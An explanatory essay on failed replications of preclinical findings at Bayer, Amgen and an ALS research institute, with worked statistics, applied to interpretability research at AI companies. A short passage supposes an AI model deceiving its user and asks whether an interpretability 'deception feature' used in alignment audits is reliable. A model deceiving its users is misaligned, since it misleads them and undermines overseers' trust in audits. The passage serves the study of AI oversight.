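# Failed replications in preclinical biomedicine, the drug industry's checks, and what they suggest for interpretability inside AI companies

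## How a laboratory finding becomes a drug programme, and what a failed replication can mean

Preclinical research is laboratory work on cells and animals, done before a treatment is tried in people. Drug companies use it for ideas about what a new medicine should act on. The German company Bayer reported in 2011, and the American company Amgen in 2012, that they could not reproduce most of the published findings they had tried to build on. The success rates were 25% at Bayer and 11% at Amgen, according to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021). That paper comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, an open effort that ran from 2013 to 2020 and repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers.

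The episode is relevant to AI companies because they now study the inner workings of their own models and hope to use the results when they check a model for dangerous behaviour. A drug company loses money if it builds on a false finding, so it needs findings to be true. Biomedicine has a longer record than interpretability for judging whether such a need makes research more reliable and which faults it leaves in place.

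### From a published finding to a medicine

Suppose a university laboratory reports that blocking a certain protein slows the growth of tumours in mice. The protein is now a candidate drug target, a molecule in the body on which a drug could act. Public money probably paid for at least part of the work. Zhou, Jackson and Ledley (2023), in *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs*, traced funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) related to 387 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. They found $247.3 billion, of which 85% went to basic research on the drugs' targets and 3.3% to the main phases of clinical trials. Industry pays for most of those trials. For the drugs it supported, the NIH spent about a quarter as much as industry on the earliest trials and about 4% as much on the largest.

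A company that is interested in the finding usually begins by repeating it. In *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research*, Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe (2015) estimate that one such replication costs $500,000 to $2 million and takes 3 to 24 months. The replication is part of target validation, in which the company runs its own experiments to check that acting on the target would affect the disease. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Early Drug Discovery and Development Guidelines*, written for academics and start-ups and last updated in 2016, lists what a team should have before it goes further, including molecules known to act on the target, genetic confirmation (for instance, from mice that lack the relevant gene), a suitable animal model and a market. The manual budgets about a year and $268,500 for this stage.

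The team then searches for a chemical, starting with a high-throughput screen, in which automated equipment tests a large library of compounds against the target. Chemists discard the compounds that only appeared to work and modify the rest to make them more potent, more selective and less toxic. The team tests the best of them in animals and applies to the regulator for permission to start human trials. By the manual's estimate, the project has now spent about $3.2 million, but that figure is for a lean cancer project that buys services from outside. *DrugGym*, a simulated testbed for drug discovery, cites an average of more than 4.5 years and $13.5 million to reach a candidate for preclinical development, a stage that half of all programmes never reach.

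Phase I trials mainly establish a safe dose. In Phase II, the company first tries to show statistically that the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests this in larger groups. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated the averages below, in 2018 dollars, in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*.

| Stage | Patients per trial | Months | Cash cost | Candidates that go on |
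|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical work | – | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
| Phase I | 51 | 27.8 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase II | 235 | 34.0 | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase III | 630 | 38.0 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| Regulator's review | – | 16.2 | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

Multiplying the last column gives 8.5%, so about one candidate in twelve gets from nonclinical work to approval. For cancer drugs the figure is 4.1%, the lowest of the 13 areas in the study. This fits the remark by Begley and Ellis, who reported Amgen's results, that cancer trials fail more often than any others. A drug that succeeds costs $172.7 million in cash, including studies after approval. Including spending on failed drugs raises the figure to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of tying up capital for years raises it to $879.3 million.

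If the protein has nothing to do with the human disease, the company will probably find out in Phase II, after spending about $40 million. A $1 million replication is worth paying for if it has a better than one in 40 chance of stopping such a programme, leaving aside the risk that it stops a good one. Skipping the check can also hurt patients. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of the nerve disease ALS and saw no benefit from any of them, although earlier research had reported benefits in that model. Eight of those compounds also failed in clinical trials, which enrolled thousands of people.

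### What one mouse experiment measures

Say the university laboratory used sixteen mice with tumours. Eight received a compound that blocks the protein, and eight received an inert injection. Three weeks later the untreated tumours averaged 1,000 cubic millimetres and the treated ones 640. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 300 cubic millimetres in each group.

The effect size is the difference between the groups, here 360 cubic millimetres. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives 1.2, which readers can compare with the same ratio from experiments that measured something else.

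Two groups of eight mice could differ this much by chance. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is 300 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 150, so the observed difference is 2.4 standard errors. If the compound did nothing, about 3% of such experiments would show a difference at least this large in either direction. This proportion is the p-value (p = 0.03). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

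The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 38 to 682 cubic millimetres. Intervals computed this way contain the true difference in 95% of experiments. So with eight mice per group, the data are compatible both with a compound that barely works and with one that works almost twice as well as it seemed to.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will reach significance if an effect of a stated size is real. For an effect of 1.2 standard deviations, two groups of eight mice have a power of about 60%. Twelve per group would raise it to 80%, the minimum the Reproducibility Project planned for when it set its sample sizes.

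A finding with a p-value of 0.03 can have much more than a 3% chance of being false. Suppose a field tests 100 proteins, ten of which really affect tumour growth, by 1.2 standard deviations. Experiments with 60% power would detect about six of those ten. At a significance threshold of 0.05, four or five of the 90 proteins with no effect would also produce significant results. About four in ten of the significant results would then be false, even if every laboratory did its work honestly and correctly.

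### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

People use the words "reproducible", "robust" and "replicable" loosely. Errington, Denis and colleagues, who ran the Reproducibility Project, distinguish them in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021). A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data also give that result. It is replicable if new data give it.

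In the mouse example, a colleague tests reproducibility by recalculating the p-value from the same sixteen tumour measurements. Leaving out one unusually large tumour, or comparing medians instead of averages, tests robustness. Replication means repeating the experiment with new mice. Every reported finding should be reproducible in the narrow sense that recalculation gives the same result. A failure there points to a mistake or a missing record, but a replication can fail without either.

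The drug companies used "reproducibility" to mean what Errington and colleagues call replication. *Believe it or not*, the Bayer letter by Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah, described its results as an analysis of the "reproducibility" of published data, though it compared those data with new experiments done by Bayer. Amgen's account used the word in the same way. The older usage persists in *Reproducible image handling and analysis*, which lists three kinds of reproducibility, one of which, "results reproducibility", means replication.

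### What a failed replication can mean

Suppose the company repeats the experiment with twelve mice per group and finds a difference of 90 cubic millimetres, with a confidence interval from −164 to 344. The result is not significant.

Perhaps the original finding was a false positive, and the protein has no effect. *Improving preclinical studies through replications* describes false positives as abundant in animal studies of treatments, because the groups of animals are small and researchers can choose which outcomes to report.

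The effect may also be real but smaller than the paper reported. Small experiments produce this error systematically. With eight mice per group and the spread given above, a difference has to exceed about 322 cubic millimetres to be significant. If the true difference is 180, any experiment that reaches significance must overstate it by at least 79%, and journals prefer to publish significant results. A replication planned around the published effect might use twelve mice per group, which gives 80% power to detect that effect but only about 30% to detect the true one, so it will probably miss the true effect. Reaching 80% power for the true effect would take about 45 mice per group.

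A failed replication can also mean that the finding holds, but under narrower conditions than its discoverers believed, perhaps only in one strain of mouse or one type of tumour. A programme that repeated 12 studies of spinal cord injury clearly replicated only two. One of those findings held only under constrained injury conditions, and the other was much weaker than in the original study.

A replication can also fail because the method includes a step that nobody wrote down. Errington and colleagues could not design any of their 193 planned experiments from the published papers alone. The missing details included how many cells to inject into a mouse and where. Sometimes the original laboratory does not know the relevant fact either. Freedman and colleagues cite estimates that between 15% and 36% of cell lines, the stocks of cells that laboratories grow and share, are misidentified or contaminated,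 and report that only a third of laboratories typically test theirs. Two teams can therefore follow the same protocol and unknowingly study different cells. Antibodies, which researchers use to detect particular proteins, cause similar trouble. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures* (Blades, Biddle and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that inadequately validated antibodies waste over $1 billion a year in the United States.

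Finally, the replicators may have made a mistake or had bad luck. Even a flawless replication with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five.

All of these possibilities predict a similarly small difference in the company's mice, so the result can't show which is correct. Its confidence interval just excludes the original 360, which is evidence against a repeat of the published effect in these particular mice, but it includes both zero and 180. To tell the explanations apart, the company would need different experiments. A much larger group of mice would help separate no effect from a modest one. Testing several strains would show whether the effect is limited to certain strains, and exchanging cells and reagents between the laboratories could expose a hidden difference in materials. A company with other targets may reasonably stop after the first failure, leaving the cause unknown.

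A finding can also replicate every time and still be wrong about its cause, because the original and the repeats may share a flaw. The compound in the example might shrink tumours by poisoning cells in a way that does not involve the protein. Any laboratory that used the same compound would then see the tumours shrink and credit the wrong target. Researchers therefore ask for genetic confirmation when validating a target, because removing the gene tests the same idea without the compound. One such check rarely settles the matter. *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer* observes that most well-established targets needed work by many independent groups over many years, and hundreds or even thousands of reported findings.

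Even a correct explanation of what happens in mice may not hold in people. Researchers call how well success in a laboratory model forecasts success in patients its predictive validity, and repeating an experiment in the same mouse model cannot measure it. A target can also be genuine but useless to a company, because blocking it is unsafe or no drug can reach it. Emmerich, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Improving target assessment in biomedical research*, urge academics to look into such questions before they try to hand a target over to industry.

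### Mechanistic interpretability and the alignment audit

Current AI systems run on neural networks, programs that acquire their abilities through training. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the resulting computations and usually do not understand them. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides one main approach into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Single artificial neurons make poor parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites the network's internal activity as a larger set of features that people can try to label, with only a few active at once.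 The explanations can be surprising. One small network learned to do clock arithmetic, in which the numbers wrap round, using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers recognised the method only after the network had learned it.

An alignment audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted aims and behaviour, often before its release. Auditors can question the model and observe its behaviour, and interpretability may also let them look inside it. Suppose researchers report a feature that becomes active when a model is deceiving its user. An auditor who relies on that report is in much the same position as the company with the protein. The feature may track deception only in the kinds of conversation the researchers tried. It may also respond to any talk of secrets, honest or not, in which case other teams could replicate the activity and the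 label would still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues count monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, and judged in January 2025 that the field was still far from achieving most of them.

### Reasoning from past cases

Forecasters can estimate how a new case will turn out by looking at how a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out. This helps people avoid becoming so absorbed in the details of their own project that they forget how often projects of that type fail. A company that feels sure of its new drug should still take the 8.5% figure into account.

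Past cases are hard to use for estimating a new case's chances because every case belongs to many classes, which have different success rates. In the estimates by Sertkaya and colleagues, cancer drugs have a 4.1% chance of getting from nonclinical work to approval, and drugs for blood disorders have a 17.8% chance. Either figure could apply to a new drug for leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Choosing a narrower class, such as leukaemia drugs that act on the same protein, makes the past cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, until there are too few to support an estimate.

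Forecasts about interpretability run into the same problem. Amgen's experience suggests that about one finding in nine will hold up. A forecaster who prefers psychology as the precedent would start from 64%, the share of 307 systematic replications in that field that found a significant effect in the original direction. The two tallies also define success differently. Drug target research is the better precedent in that a company meant to act on the results. But researchers who hold a neural network's weights can copy it exactly and inspect and alter each step of its computation, which nobody can do with a mouse.

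## Company checks before 2011 and the Bayer report

For years, people in the drug industry suspected that many published findings were unreliable, but they rarely said so in print. *Academic bias & biotech failures*, a 2011 post on the blog LifeSciVC, described an "unspoken rule" among investors that an industrial laboratory will fail to repeat at least half of the studies in even the top academic journals. Bruce Booth, the blog post's author and a partner at the venture capital firm Atlas Venture, said that dozens of experienced research managers who had retested academic findings backed the figure, but he gave no counts. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, had found nothing recent on the question.

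Booth's example was a start-up that Atlas had considered in 2008 and turned down. The start-up spent about $5 million trying to build on its academic founder's results and could never repeat them. The founder's notebooks later showed that the laboratory had ignored its negative data. Booth thought fabrication was rare. More often, he suspected, laboratories published their best experiment instead of a typical one, or got results that depended on their particular cells and serum. He advised investors to distrust a finding from a single laboratory and to pay an independent one to repeat it before investing.

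The Bayer scientists Florian Prinz, Thomas Schlange and Khusru Asadullah began their 2011 letter by noting that the success rate of new projects in Phase II had fallen from 28% in 2006–2007 to 18% in 2008–2009. PharmaTimes' *Phase II failures on the rise, CMR analysis finds* (2011) reported that these figures came from 16 companies that together accounted for about 60% of the world's spending on drug research. Insufficient efficacy was the most common reason for failure, given for 44 of the 87 failed projects with a stated reason. Prinz and colleagues inferred that disease models often predict poorly and that many targets are questionable.

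The Phase II data only partly support that inference. Companies stopped another 25 of the 87 projects for strategic reasons, and 16 of those involved well-established targets. John Arrowsmith, who published the analysis, suspected that too many companies were developing similar drugs. In data from 2010 to 2018, Phase II success had still risen only slightly, according to Endpoints News' *PhI may still be a killing field of failure*.

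### The ALS retests

The best-documented check from this period came from a non-profit, the ALS Therapy Development Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which screens possible treatments for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) in mice. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and patients become paralysed and die. Like a drug company, the institute needs findings it can build on.

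Most of this research uses a mouse with 23 copies of a mutant human gene, SOD1, that causes some inherited cases of the disease. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that lengthened this mouse's life. Only one of those treatments, riluzole, had helped patients, and it gave them about two extra months. *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model* (Scott, Kranz and colleagues, 2008) reports that the institute tested more than 70 drugs, some of them from those publications, in 18,000 mice over five years. No drug lengthened or shortened survival by a statistically significant amount. The team had expected to confirm some of the published benefits and use those drugs as benchmarks for new ones.

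The table shows eight of the retests. Each had more than 90% power to detect the published effect.

| Drug | Published gain in lifespan | Mice per group, published | Mice per group, retest | Retest survival in days, untreated / treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 49% | 24–28 | 40 | 133.9 / 136.4 |
| Celecoxib | 19–25% | 12–28 | 90 | 129.8 / 130.5 |
| Sodium phenylbutyrate | 22% | 20 | 24 | 132.6 / 132.4 |
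| Creatine | 18–20% | 6–12 | 40 | 126.0 / 126.9 |
| Thalidomide (100 mg/kg) | 16% | 10–12 | 24 | 134.5 / 131.9 |
| Minocycline | 16% | 7 | 48 | 135.7 / 134.9 |
| Ceftriaxone | 11% | 20 | 63 | 128.0 / 129.3 |
| Riluzole | 9–10% | 8–11 | 40 | 132.3 / 134.9 |

Some retests departed from the original method. For instance, the institute started thalidomide when the mice were 50 days old, not 30 days old as in the published studies. A difference like that might explain one failure, but such differences seem unlikely to explain all eight.

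Scott and colleagues examined the survival records of 5,429 of their own mice to find out where the published benefits had come from. Most died of ALS, at an average age of 134 days. About 10% died of other causes, such as infection or an injection injury, at an average age of 100 days. Another 2.6% had lost some copies of the mutant gene, which made their disease milder, and they lived for about 195 days. Littermates tended to die at similar ages, and females outlived males by about four days.

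Each of these facts can produce a false drug effect. If two long-lived littermates with too few gene copies are assigned to the treated group of a small study, the drug appears to work. To measure how often this happens, the team simulated studies. They drew mice at random from the records of untreated animals, labeled some "treated" and the rest "control", and compared the average lifespans. No mouse had received a drug, so every difference was noise. With four mice per group and no exclusions, the averages differed by more than 5% in 58% of the simulated studies. Removing the mice with too few gene copies lowered this to 54%, and also removing those that had died of other causes lowered it to 36%. Splitting littermates evenly between the groups lowered it to 30%. Balancing the sexes made little difference.

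Larger groups helped only when combined with the exclusions. Even 50 mice per group left too many false effects without the exclusions, while 24 per group brought them close to zero when the team also used matched littermates and made the exclusions. About 60% of the published studies the team reviewed had used five to ten mice per group. Most did not discuss exclusions or litters.

Scott and colleagues then compared 81 published effects with the largest differences that their simulation had produced by chance. Sixty-nine fell within that range, and they concluded that most of the published effects were probably noise. The comparison alone can't establish this, because a real effect of moderate size would also fall within the range. For 24 of the 69, the conclusion also depends on assuming that the original researchers had not excluded the unsuitable mice. The retests are stronger evidence,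 because the drugs had a good chance to work in them and still showed no effect.

The team recommended at least 24 mice per group, with littermates and sexes balanced, and asked that neither the technicians nor the investigators know which animals were receiving the drug. They also wanted a uniform definition of death. Researchers kill a mouse for humane reasons once it is close to dying, and 27 laboratories had used 20 slightly different criteria for deciding when. The institute considered a mouse to have reached that point if it could not right itself within 30 seconds of being placed on its side.

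Riluzole, then the only approved drug for ALS, also failed the retest. Scott and colleagues thought the original mouse result was most likely a false positive, but they allowed that the drug might have a real effect too small for their study to detect. They calculated that reliably detecting even the four-day difference between the sexes would take more than 200 mice per group. They also raised the possibility that 23 copies of the mutant gene cause a disease so aggressive that almost no drug could slow it. In that case, useful drugs would fail in these mice along with useless ones. So the retests are good evidence that the published mouse results were wrong, but much weaker evidence that the drugs could not help people.

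The institute had tested more than 100 drugs by 2014. Earlier studies had reported benefits for many of them but not all, so some of its negative results were not failed replications. Of the eight drugs that also failed in human trials, lithium was especially costly. One laboratory had reported that it extended the lives of the mice by 30 days, and a small trial suggested that it helped patients. Many patients began taking it on their own initiative. Three large trials followed, which together cost well over $100 million, and none found a benefit. Meanwhile, other laboratories had failed to repeat the mouse result. The untreated mice in the original study had died about 20 days earlier than such mice usually do, which would have made any treated group look good by comparison.

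The institute estimated that a proper test of one drug in mice, including safety work and three doses, costs about $330,000. Researchers who accepted the institute's results did not necessarily want to require such a test. In a *Nature* article republished by Scientific American (2014), the neurologist Leonard van den Berg said that many ALS researchers would consider other preclinical evidence enough to begin a human trial.

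Scott and colleagues published the survival time of every mouse in the eight retests, so a sceptic can redo the analysis. The institute did not publish most of its later testing.

### What Bayer counted

Bayer's scientists had also been repeatedly disappointed when they tried to validate drug targets from the literature. Prinz and colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of published laboratory results with a company's attempts to reproduce them, so they made one from projects Bayer had already run.

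Bayer researchers sent a questionnaire to the scientists in the company's target discovery group. The questions covered which published data each project had relied on, what Bayer had found in its own experiments, how the two compared, which laboratory models each side had used and what had happened to the project. Twenty-three laboratory heads replied. Their answers described 67 projects from the previous four years, 47 of them in oncology and the rest in women's health and cardiovascular disease.

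In 14 of the 67 projects, the published data agreed completely with Bayer's own, and in 43 there were serious inconsistencies. In some of the other ten, the main results or part of them held up, while others had relied almost entirely on Bayer's own data and so hardly tested the literature. Marginal Revolution's *How good is published academic research?* quotes these counts from a news report. The 14 projects make up 21% of the total, or 25% if the ten mixed cases are left out. Prinz and colleagues gave the figure as about 20–25%.

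Asadullah, who led target discovery at Bayer, gave the news reporter two examples of published findings that the company could not confirm. Some papers had reported that certain genes were unusually active in particular types of tumour. Others had reported that cells multiplied more slowly after researchers silenced a target gene. If the gene is no more active in tumours, or silencing it does not slow the cells, there is much less reason to make a cancer drug against it.

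The news report also stated that Bayer had discontinued the inconsistent projects, which it put at 65% of the total. Prinz and colleagues, however, wrote that the inconsistencies ended most of these projects and considerably prolonged the others. They did not publish separate numbers for the two outcomes.

Bayer's projects fared no better when its scientists copied the published model exactly than when they changed the experiment, which makes it less likely that the changes caused the failures. The changes included using different cell lines or measurements and applying the finding to another disease. Prinz and colleagues described an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a sound result also appeared in other models and an unsound one failed even under the published procedure. Unrecorded steps in the original methods could still explain some failures. Prinz and colleagues did not report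 whether Bayer had asked the original researchers for missing details.

Prinz and colleagues also looked for anything that could have predicted which findings would hold up. Journal prestige did not, nor did the number of papers on the target or the number of independent groups behind them. The last result casts doubt on Booth's advice to wait until other laboratories have confirmed a finding. Groups that share a flawed compound can all be wrong, and journals may accept only the confirmations. But 67 projects are too few to show that independent confirmation is worthless. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.24 to reach statistical significance, so Bayer could easily have missed a modest benefit. The team published no correlation figures that would help settle this.

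Booth's other suggestion, to repeat the experiment before investing, takes a lot of staff time. A validation project at Bayer lasted 6 to 12 months on average and sometimes required the equivalent of three or four full-time employees, for a total of 1.5 to 4 person-years. Few academic laboratories could devote that much work to checking somebody else's paper.

### How much the Bayer figures can support

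The letter had not been peer reviewed, according to the news report, and its evidence was a survey of Bayer's own staff. The heads of laboratories judged their own projects, in most cases presumably after they knew how the projects had ended. Prinz and colleagues gave no threshold for calling two sets of data inconsistent, so two respondents could have classified the same result differently. They also did not state how many people had received the questionnaire. Scientists who remembered a disappointing project may have been more likely to reply, though the news report described the 67 projects as the majority of Bayer's work in these fields over the period.

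The sample was small, as the authors acknowledged. If the projects had been selected at random, the 95% confidence interval around the success rate of 14 out of 67 would run from about 13% to 32%. But Bayer picked findings that looked exciting and commercially promising, and exciting results are more likely than dull ones to be overstated. The sample is therefore a poor guide to the whole biomedical literature, though it is close to the right one for a company deciding whether to trust the next exciting paper.

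Counting projects instead of experiments probably made the record look worse. The case for a target might depend on five experiments. If each had a 73% chance of holding up, independently of the others, all five would hold up only 21% of the time, which is Bayer's rate of complete agreement. The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that results on the same target tend to hold up or fail together, which would make the gap between the experiment and project rates smaller than in this example. Nobody can calculate how much smaller without a count of experiments.

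Bayer also applied a commercial test, ending projects when the evidence was, in the authors' words, "insufficient to justify further investments". A company may reasonably drop a compound that shrinks tumours half as much as a paper reported, or one that works in only a single cell line, even though both effects are real. The 43 inconsistent projects involved findings that Bayer had trouble using, an unknown share of which were false. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) includes the Bayer survey in a table of replication efforts from many fields, and its committee warns that the percentages in such efforts depend strongly on how researchers define success.

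Prinz and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They wrote that other laboratories might also fail to reproduce Bayer's results, and that they were not claiming their own data were correct and other people's false. They did not allege fraud, and they knew of no retractions among the papers involved. They also cited two large gene-silencing screens that the same people ran five months apart, using the same tools in the same laboratory. Agreement within and between the screens ranged from 32% to 99%, depending on the method of analysis.

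Bayer's scientists nevertheless had reasons to trust their own work. Their validation experiments had to produce tests that other departments could run and that chemists could later use to improve a compound. Several specialised laboratories often worked on the same project. A careless experiment would therefore soon have caused trouble inside the company. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that Bayer did the experiments badly, although it applies better to the projects that continued, because when Bayer stopped a project, no later department had a reason to discover that the finding had been right.

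For that reason the survey can't show how many good targets Bayer discarded. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* raises the same problem for the whole field. It treats preclinical research as a kind of diagnostic test for new treatments, and argues that nobody has established how the test performs on treatments that really work, or how much wrongly rejecting one harms society compared with wrongly advancing a useless one. If good targets are rare and trials are expensive, a strict check may be worthwhile even if it loses some good targets, but Bayer's figures don't help to decide how strict it should be.

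Because Bayer did not name the papers, other researchers could not investigate any of this. The original authors could not point out mistakes in Bayer's method, and nobody could test whether a third laboratory would get Bayer's results or theirs. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (Errington, Iorns and colleagues, 2014) noted that Bayer had also withheld its methods, its data and how it chose what to test. The same was true of Amgen's report the following year. *Cancer reproducibility project yields first results* (Mullard, 2017) nevertheless credits the two surveys with galvanising biomedical researchers.

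## The Amgen report of 2012: six of 53 landmark studies confirmed

Amgen's failed replications became public because C. Glenn Begley, its head of blood and cancer research, was about to leave. *The Problem of Irreproducible Bioscience Research* (Flier, 2022) reports that by late 2010 Begley had held the job for nearly ten years. His teams had often failed to reproduce the academic findings they wanted to build on, and Amgen had published none of those failures. The company's leaders agreed to let Begley publish a summary, and he asked Lee Ellis, a cancer surgeon at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, to write it with him. *Nature* published it in March 2012.

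Begley and Ellis described 53 "landmark" papers whose findings Amgen had tried to confirm over the previous decade, before starting research that depended on them. Amgen had deliberately chosen papers that described something completely new, such as a fresh way of attacking cancers or a new use for an existing drug, and it expected some to fail. It confirmed the findings of six, or 11%.

### How Amgen tested the papers

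The replication team had about 100 scientists, according to a Reuters report carried by Fox News. They tested findings in the published laboratory model and in others, because a drug programme needs an effect that holds under a wider range of conditions than a single paper has to show.

When a finding failed, Amgen tried to contact the original authors. Some discussed the discrepancy, sent antibodies and other materials, or directed the repeat experiments, occasionally in their own laboratories. Where the authors cooperated, an unrecorded step or a difference in materials is less likely to have caused the failure. Bayer's scientists had reported no such contact.

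In *The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data* (2014), a set of slides for the US president's science advisers, Begley gave more detail about what had gone wrong. In some cases, the original investigators could not reproduce their data in their own laboratory with their own reagents. In others, the specific data held up but the general finding did not. Some authors had published a single experiment that did not represent the rest of their results.

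Begley told Reuters that he had met one such author for breakfast at a cancer conference and explained that Amgen had repeated the experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The author replied that his laboratory had done it six times, got the result once and published that one because it made the best story. If an experiment has a 5% chance of giving a false positive, six attempts have a 26% chance of giving at least one. If the result really appeared one time in six, the chance of missing it 50 times in a row would be about one in 9,000.

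In Xconomy's *Scientific Reproducibility*, Begley wrote that he thought it reasonable to expect a paper's "big idea", usually the claim in its title, to hold up when a biological experiment is repeated, but unrealistic to demand that every detail come out the same. He wrote that many investigators could not confirm even the big idea when they repeated their experiments blinded, without knowing which samples had received the treatment.

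The 2012 paper used a more commercial definition of failure. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who reviewed it on the blog Science-Based Medicine, noted that "non-reproduced" meant "not being sufficiently robust to drive a drug-development programme". As at Bayer, a real effect confined to one cell line could therefore count as a failure. Begley and Ellis did not publish how many of the 47 failures were of this kind and how many were findings the original researchers could not repeat themselves.

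### Citations, new fields and clinical trials

Begley and Ellis also compared how often other researchers had cited the confirmed and unconfirmed papers. They grouped the papers by journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year.

| Journal's impact factor | Papers | Average citations if not confirmed (range) | Average citations if confirmed (range) |
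|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 21 | 248 (3–800) | 231 (82–519) |
| 5–19 | 32 | 169 (6–1,909) | 13 (3–24) |

Steckler (2015), in *Preclinical data reproducibility for R&D*, took the Amgen data to suggest that irreproducible studies may have more impact than reproducible ones. The table gives only weak support for this. In the most prestigious journals, the two groups had nearly the same average number of citations. The gap in the second row is large, but that row contains at most three of the six confirmed papers. The first row must contain at least three, because two papers with 82 and 519 citations would average about 300, not 231. One paper with 1,909 citations also raises the unconfirmed average in the second row from about 108 to 169.

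Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Pandora's Box* describes an analysis of replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals, in which papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports the opposite for a sample of computer models of biological processes from 2013 to 2020, in which the reproducible models averaged 3.4 more citations than the others.

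The table better supports the more modest point that researchers kept citing findings Amgen had been unable to confirm. They could not have known about the failures, because Amgen had not published them.

According to Begley and Ellis, some of the unconfirmed papers had started whole fields, with hundreds of later publications that extended parts of the original observation without testing whether it was true. Such publications add little evidence for the original finding, which may help explain why the number of papers on a target did not predict success at Bayer.

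Other unconfirmed papers had led to clinical trials, so many patients had probably volunteered for treatments that were unlikely to work. Begley and Ellis did not name the fields or the trials, which irritated Gorski because readers could not judge the damage or help limit it. The lithium trials in ALS are a documented case of such harm, but nobody outside Amgen can tell how common such cases were among the 47 unconfirmed studies.

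### The six confirmed papers and the six red flags

Begley and Ellis reported that in the six confirmed studies, researchers had paid close attention to controls, reagents and investigator bias, and had described their complete data. In the unconfirmed work, the people analysing the data often knew which samples came from the treated group. Researchers frequently presented the result of a single experiment, and sometimes admitted that they had selected experiments that supported their hypothesis. Begley and Ellis added that journals had no rule requiring researchers to report all their data, and that researchers often removed some of it during peer review.

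Begley turned these observations into six questions for judging any paper and published them in *Nature* in 2013. EASE's *Six red flags for suspect work* (2013), a digest for science editors, lists them. For each question, the table gives Begley's answer for high-profile studies and an example of the problem, both from the 2014 slides.

| Question | Begley's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers work blinded? | Almost never | Researchers counted dying cells in tumour samples by eye |
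| Did they repeat the basic experiments? | Often not | A survival graph for groups of four and five mice implied that 2.5 mice had died |
| Did they present all the results? | Typically not | Authors showed only a slice of the image from a protein test |
| Did they show positive and negative controls? | Typically not | Authors credited a compound's effect to one enzyme, though it acts on 16 of that type |
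| Did they validate the reagents? | Frequently not | The same antibodies gave different patterns in two figures |
| Did they use appropriate statistical tests? | Typically not | A graph had error bars but no statement of how many measurements lay behind them |

Begley blamed these faults on sloppiness, exaggeration and desperation, and said he was not talking about fraud. Lab Online's *The road to reproducible research* reports that Begley would insist on blinding if he could change only one thing. A researcher who hopes a treatment works, and knows which slides come from treated animals, will tend to settle doubtful cases in its favour. Repeating the experiment doesn't remove this bias if the same person counts the cells the same way each time.

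The six questions are sensible, but Amgen's results are weak evidence that they predict which papers will replicate. Begley and Ellis did not say how many of the 47 unconfirmed papers had each fault, or whether any of the six confirmed ones had it too. They compared the two groups after learning the outcomes, when it is easy to notice carelessness in the failures and overlook it in the successes. If high-profile studies are almost never blinded, a lack of blinding also does little to predict which ones will replicate. For a better test, reviewers could score a set of papers before anyone tried to replicate them, and then compare the scores with the results.

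### Findings that nobody outside Amgen could check

Amgen released neither the titles of the 53 papers nor its protocols and data. Gorski looked for a list and found none, even in an online supplement. He found it ironic that a paper about irreproducible research gave readers too little detail to check its own conclusions. Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, made the same criticism of the Amgen and Bayer reports, writing that "their own findings could never be reproduced". By contrast, four years before the Amgen report, the ALS institute had published the survival time of every mouse in its eight retests.

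Amgen did not name the papers that failed, partly because of confidentiality agreements. According to Begley's slides, investigators often required Amgen to sign one before they would exchange reagents or let its scientists into their laboratories. Reuters reported that these agreements barred Amgen from revealing results that contradicted the published ones. Begley told Reuters that "the world will never know" which papers had failed.

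This is a partial answer to the critics. Without the agreements, Amgen would have had fewer chances to test a finding with the authors' own materials, and its failed replications would have been easier to dismiss as its own mistakes. The company wanted the results to decide whether to start a drug programme, and it could do that without publishing them.

But only some authors had demanded secrecy, and Gorski asked why Begley and Ellis had not named the other papers. He wondered whether they or *Nature* feared lawsuits. He also objected that the *Nature* paper did not mention the confidentiality agreements. An agreement to protect one laboratory's identity would not obviously have prevented Amgen from publishing totals, such as how many authors cooperated or how many findings held in the original model but failed in others. With those totals, readers could have answered some of the most important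 questions about the 11%.

As at Bayer, the original researchers could not defend their work in public. When Amgen contacted them, their most common response was "you didn't do it right", and sometimes they may have been correct. Phil Sharp, a cancer biologist and Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Reuters that even rigorous results might appear only under very specific conditions, because a cancer cell can respond differently when its surroundings change.

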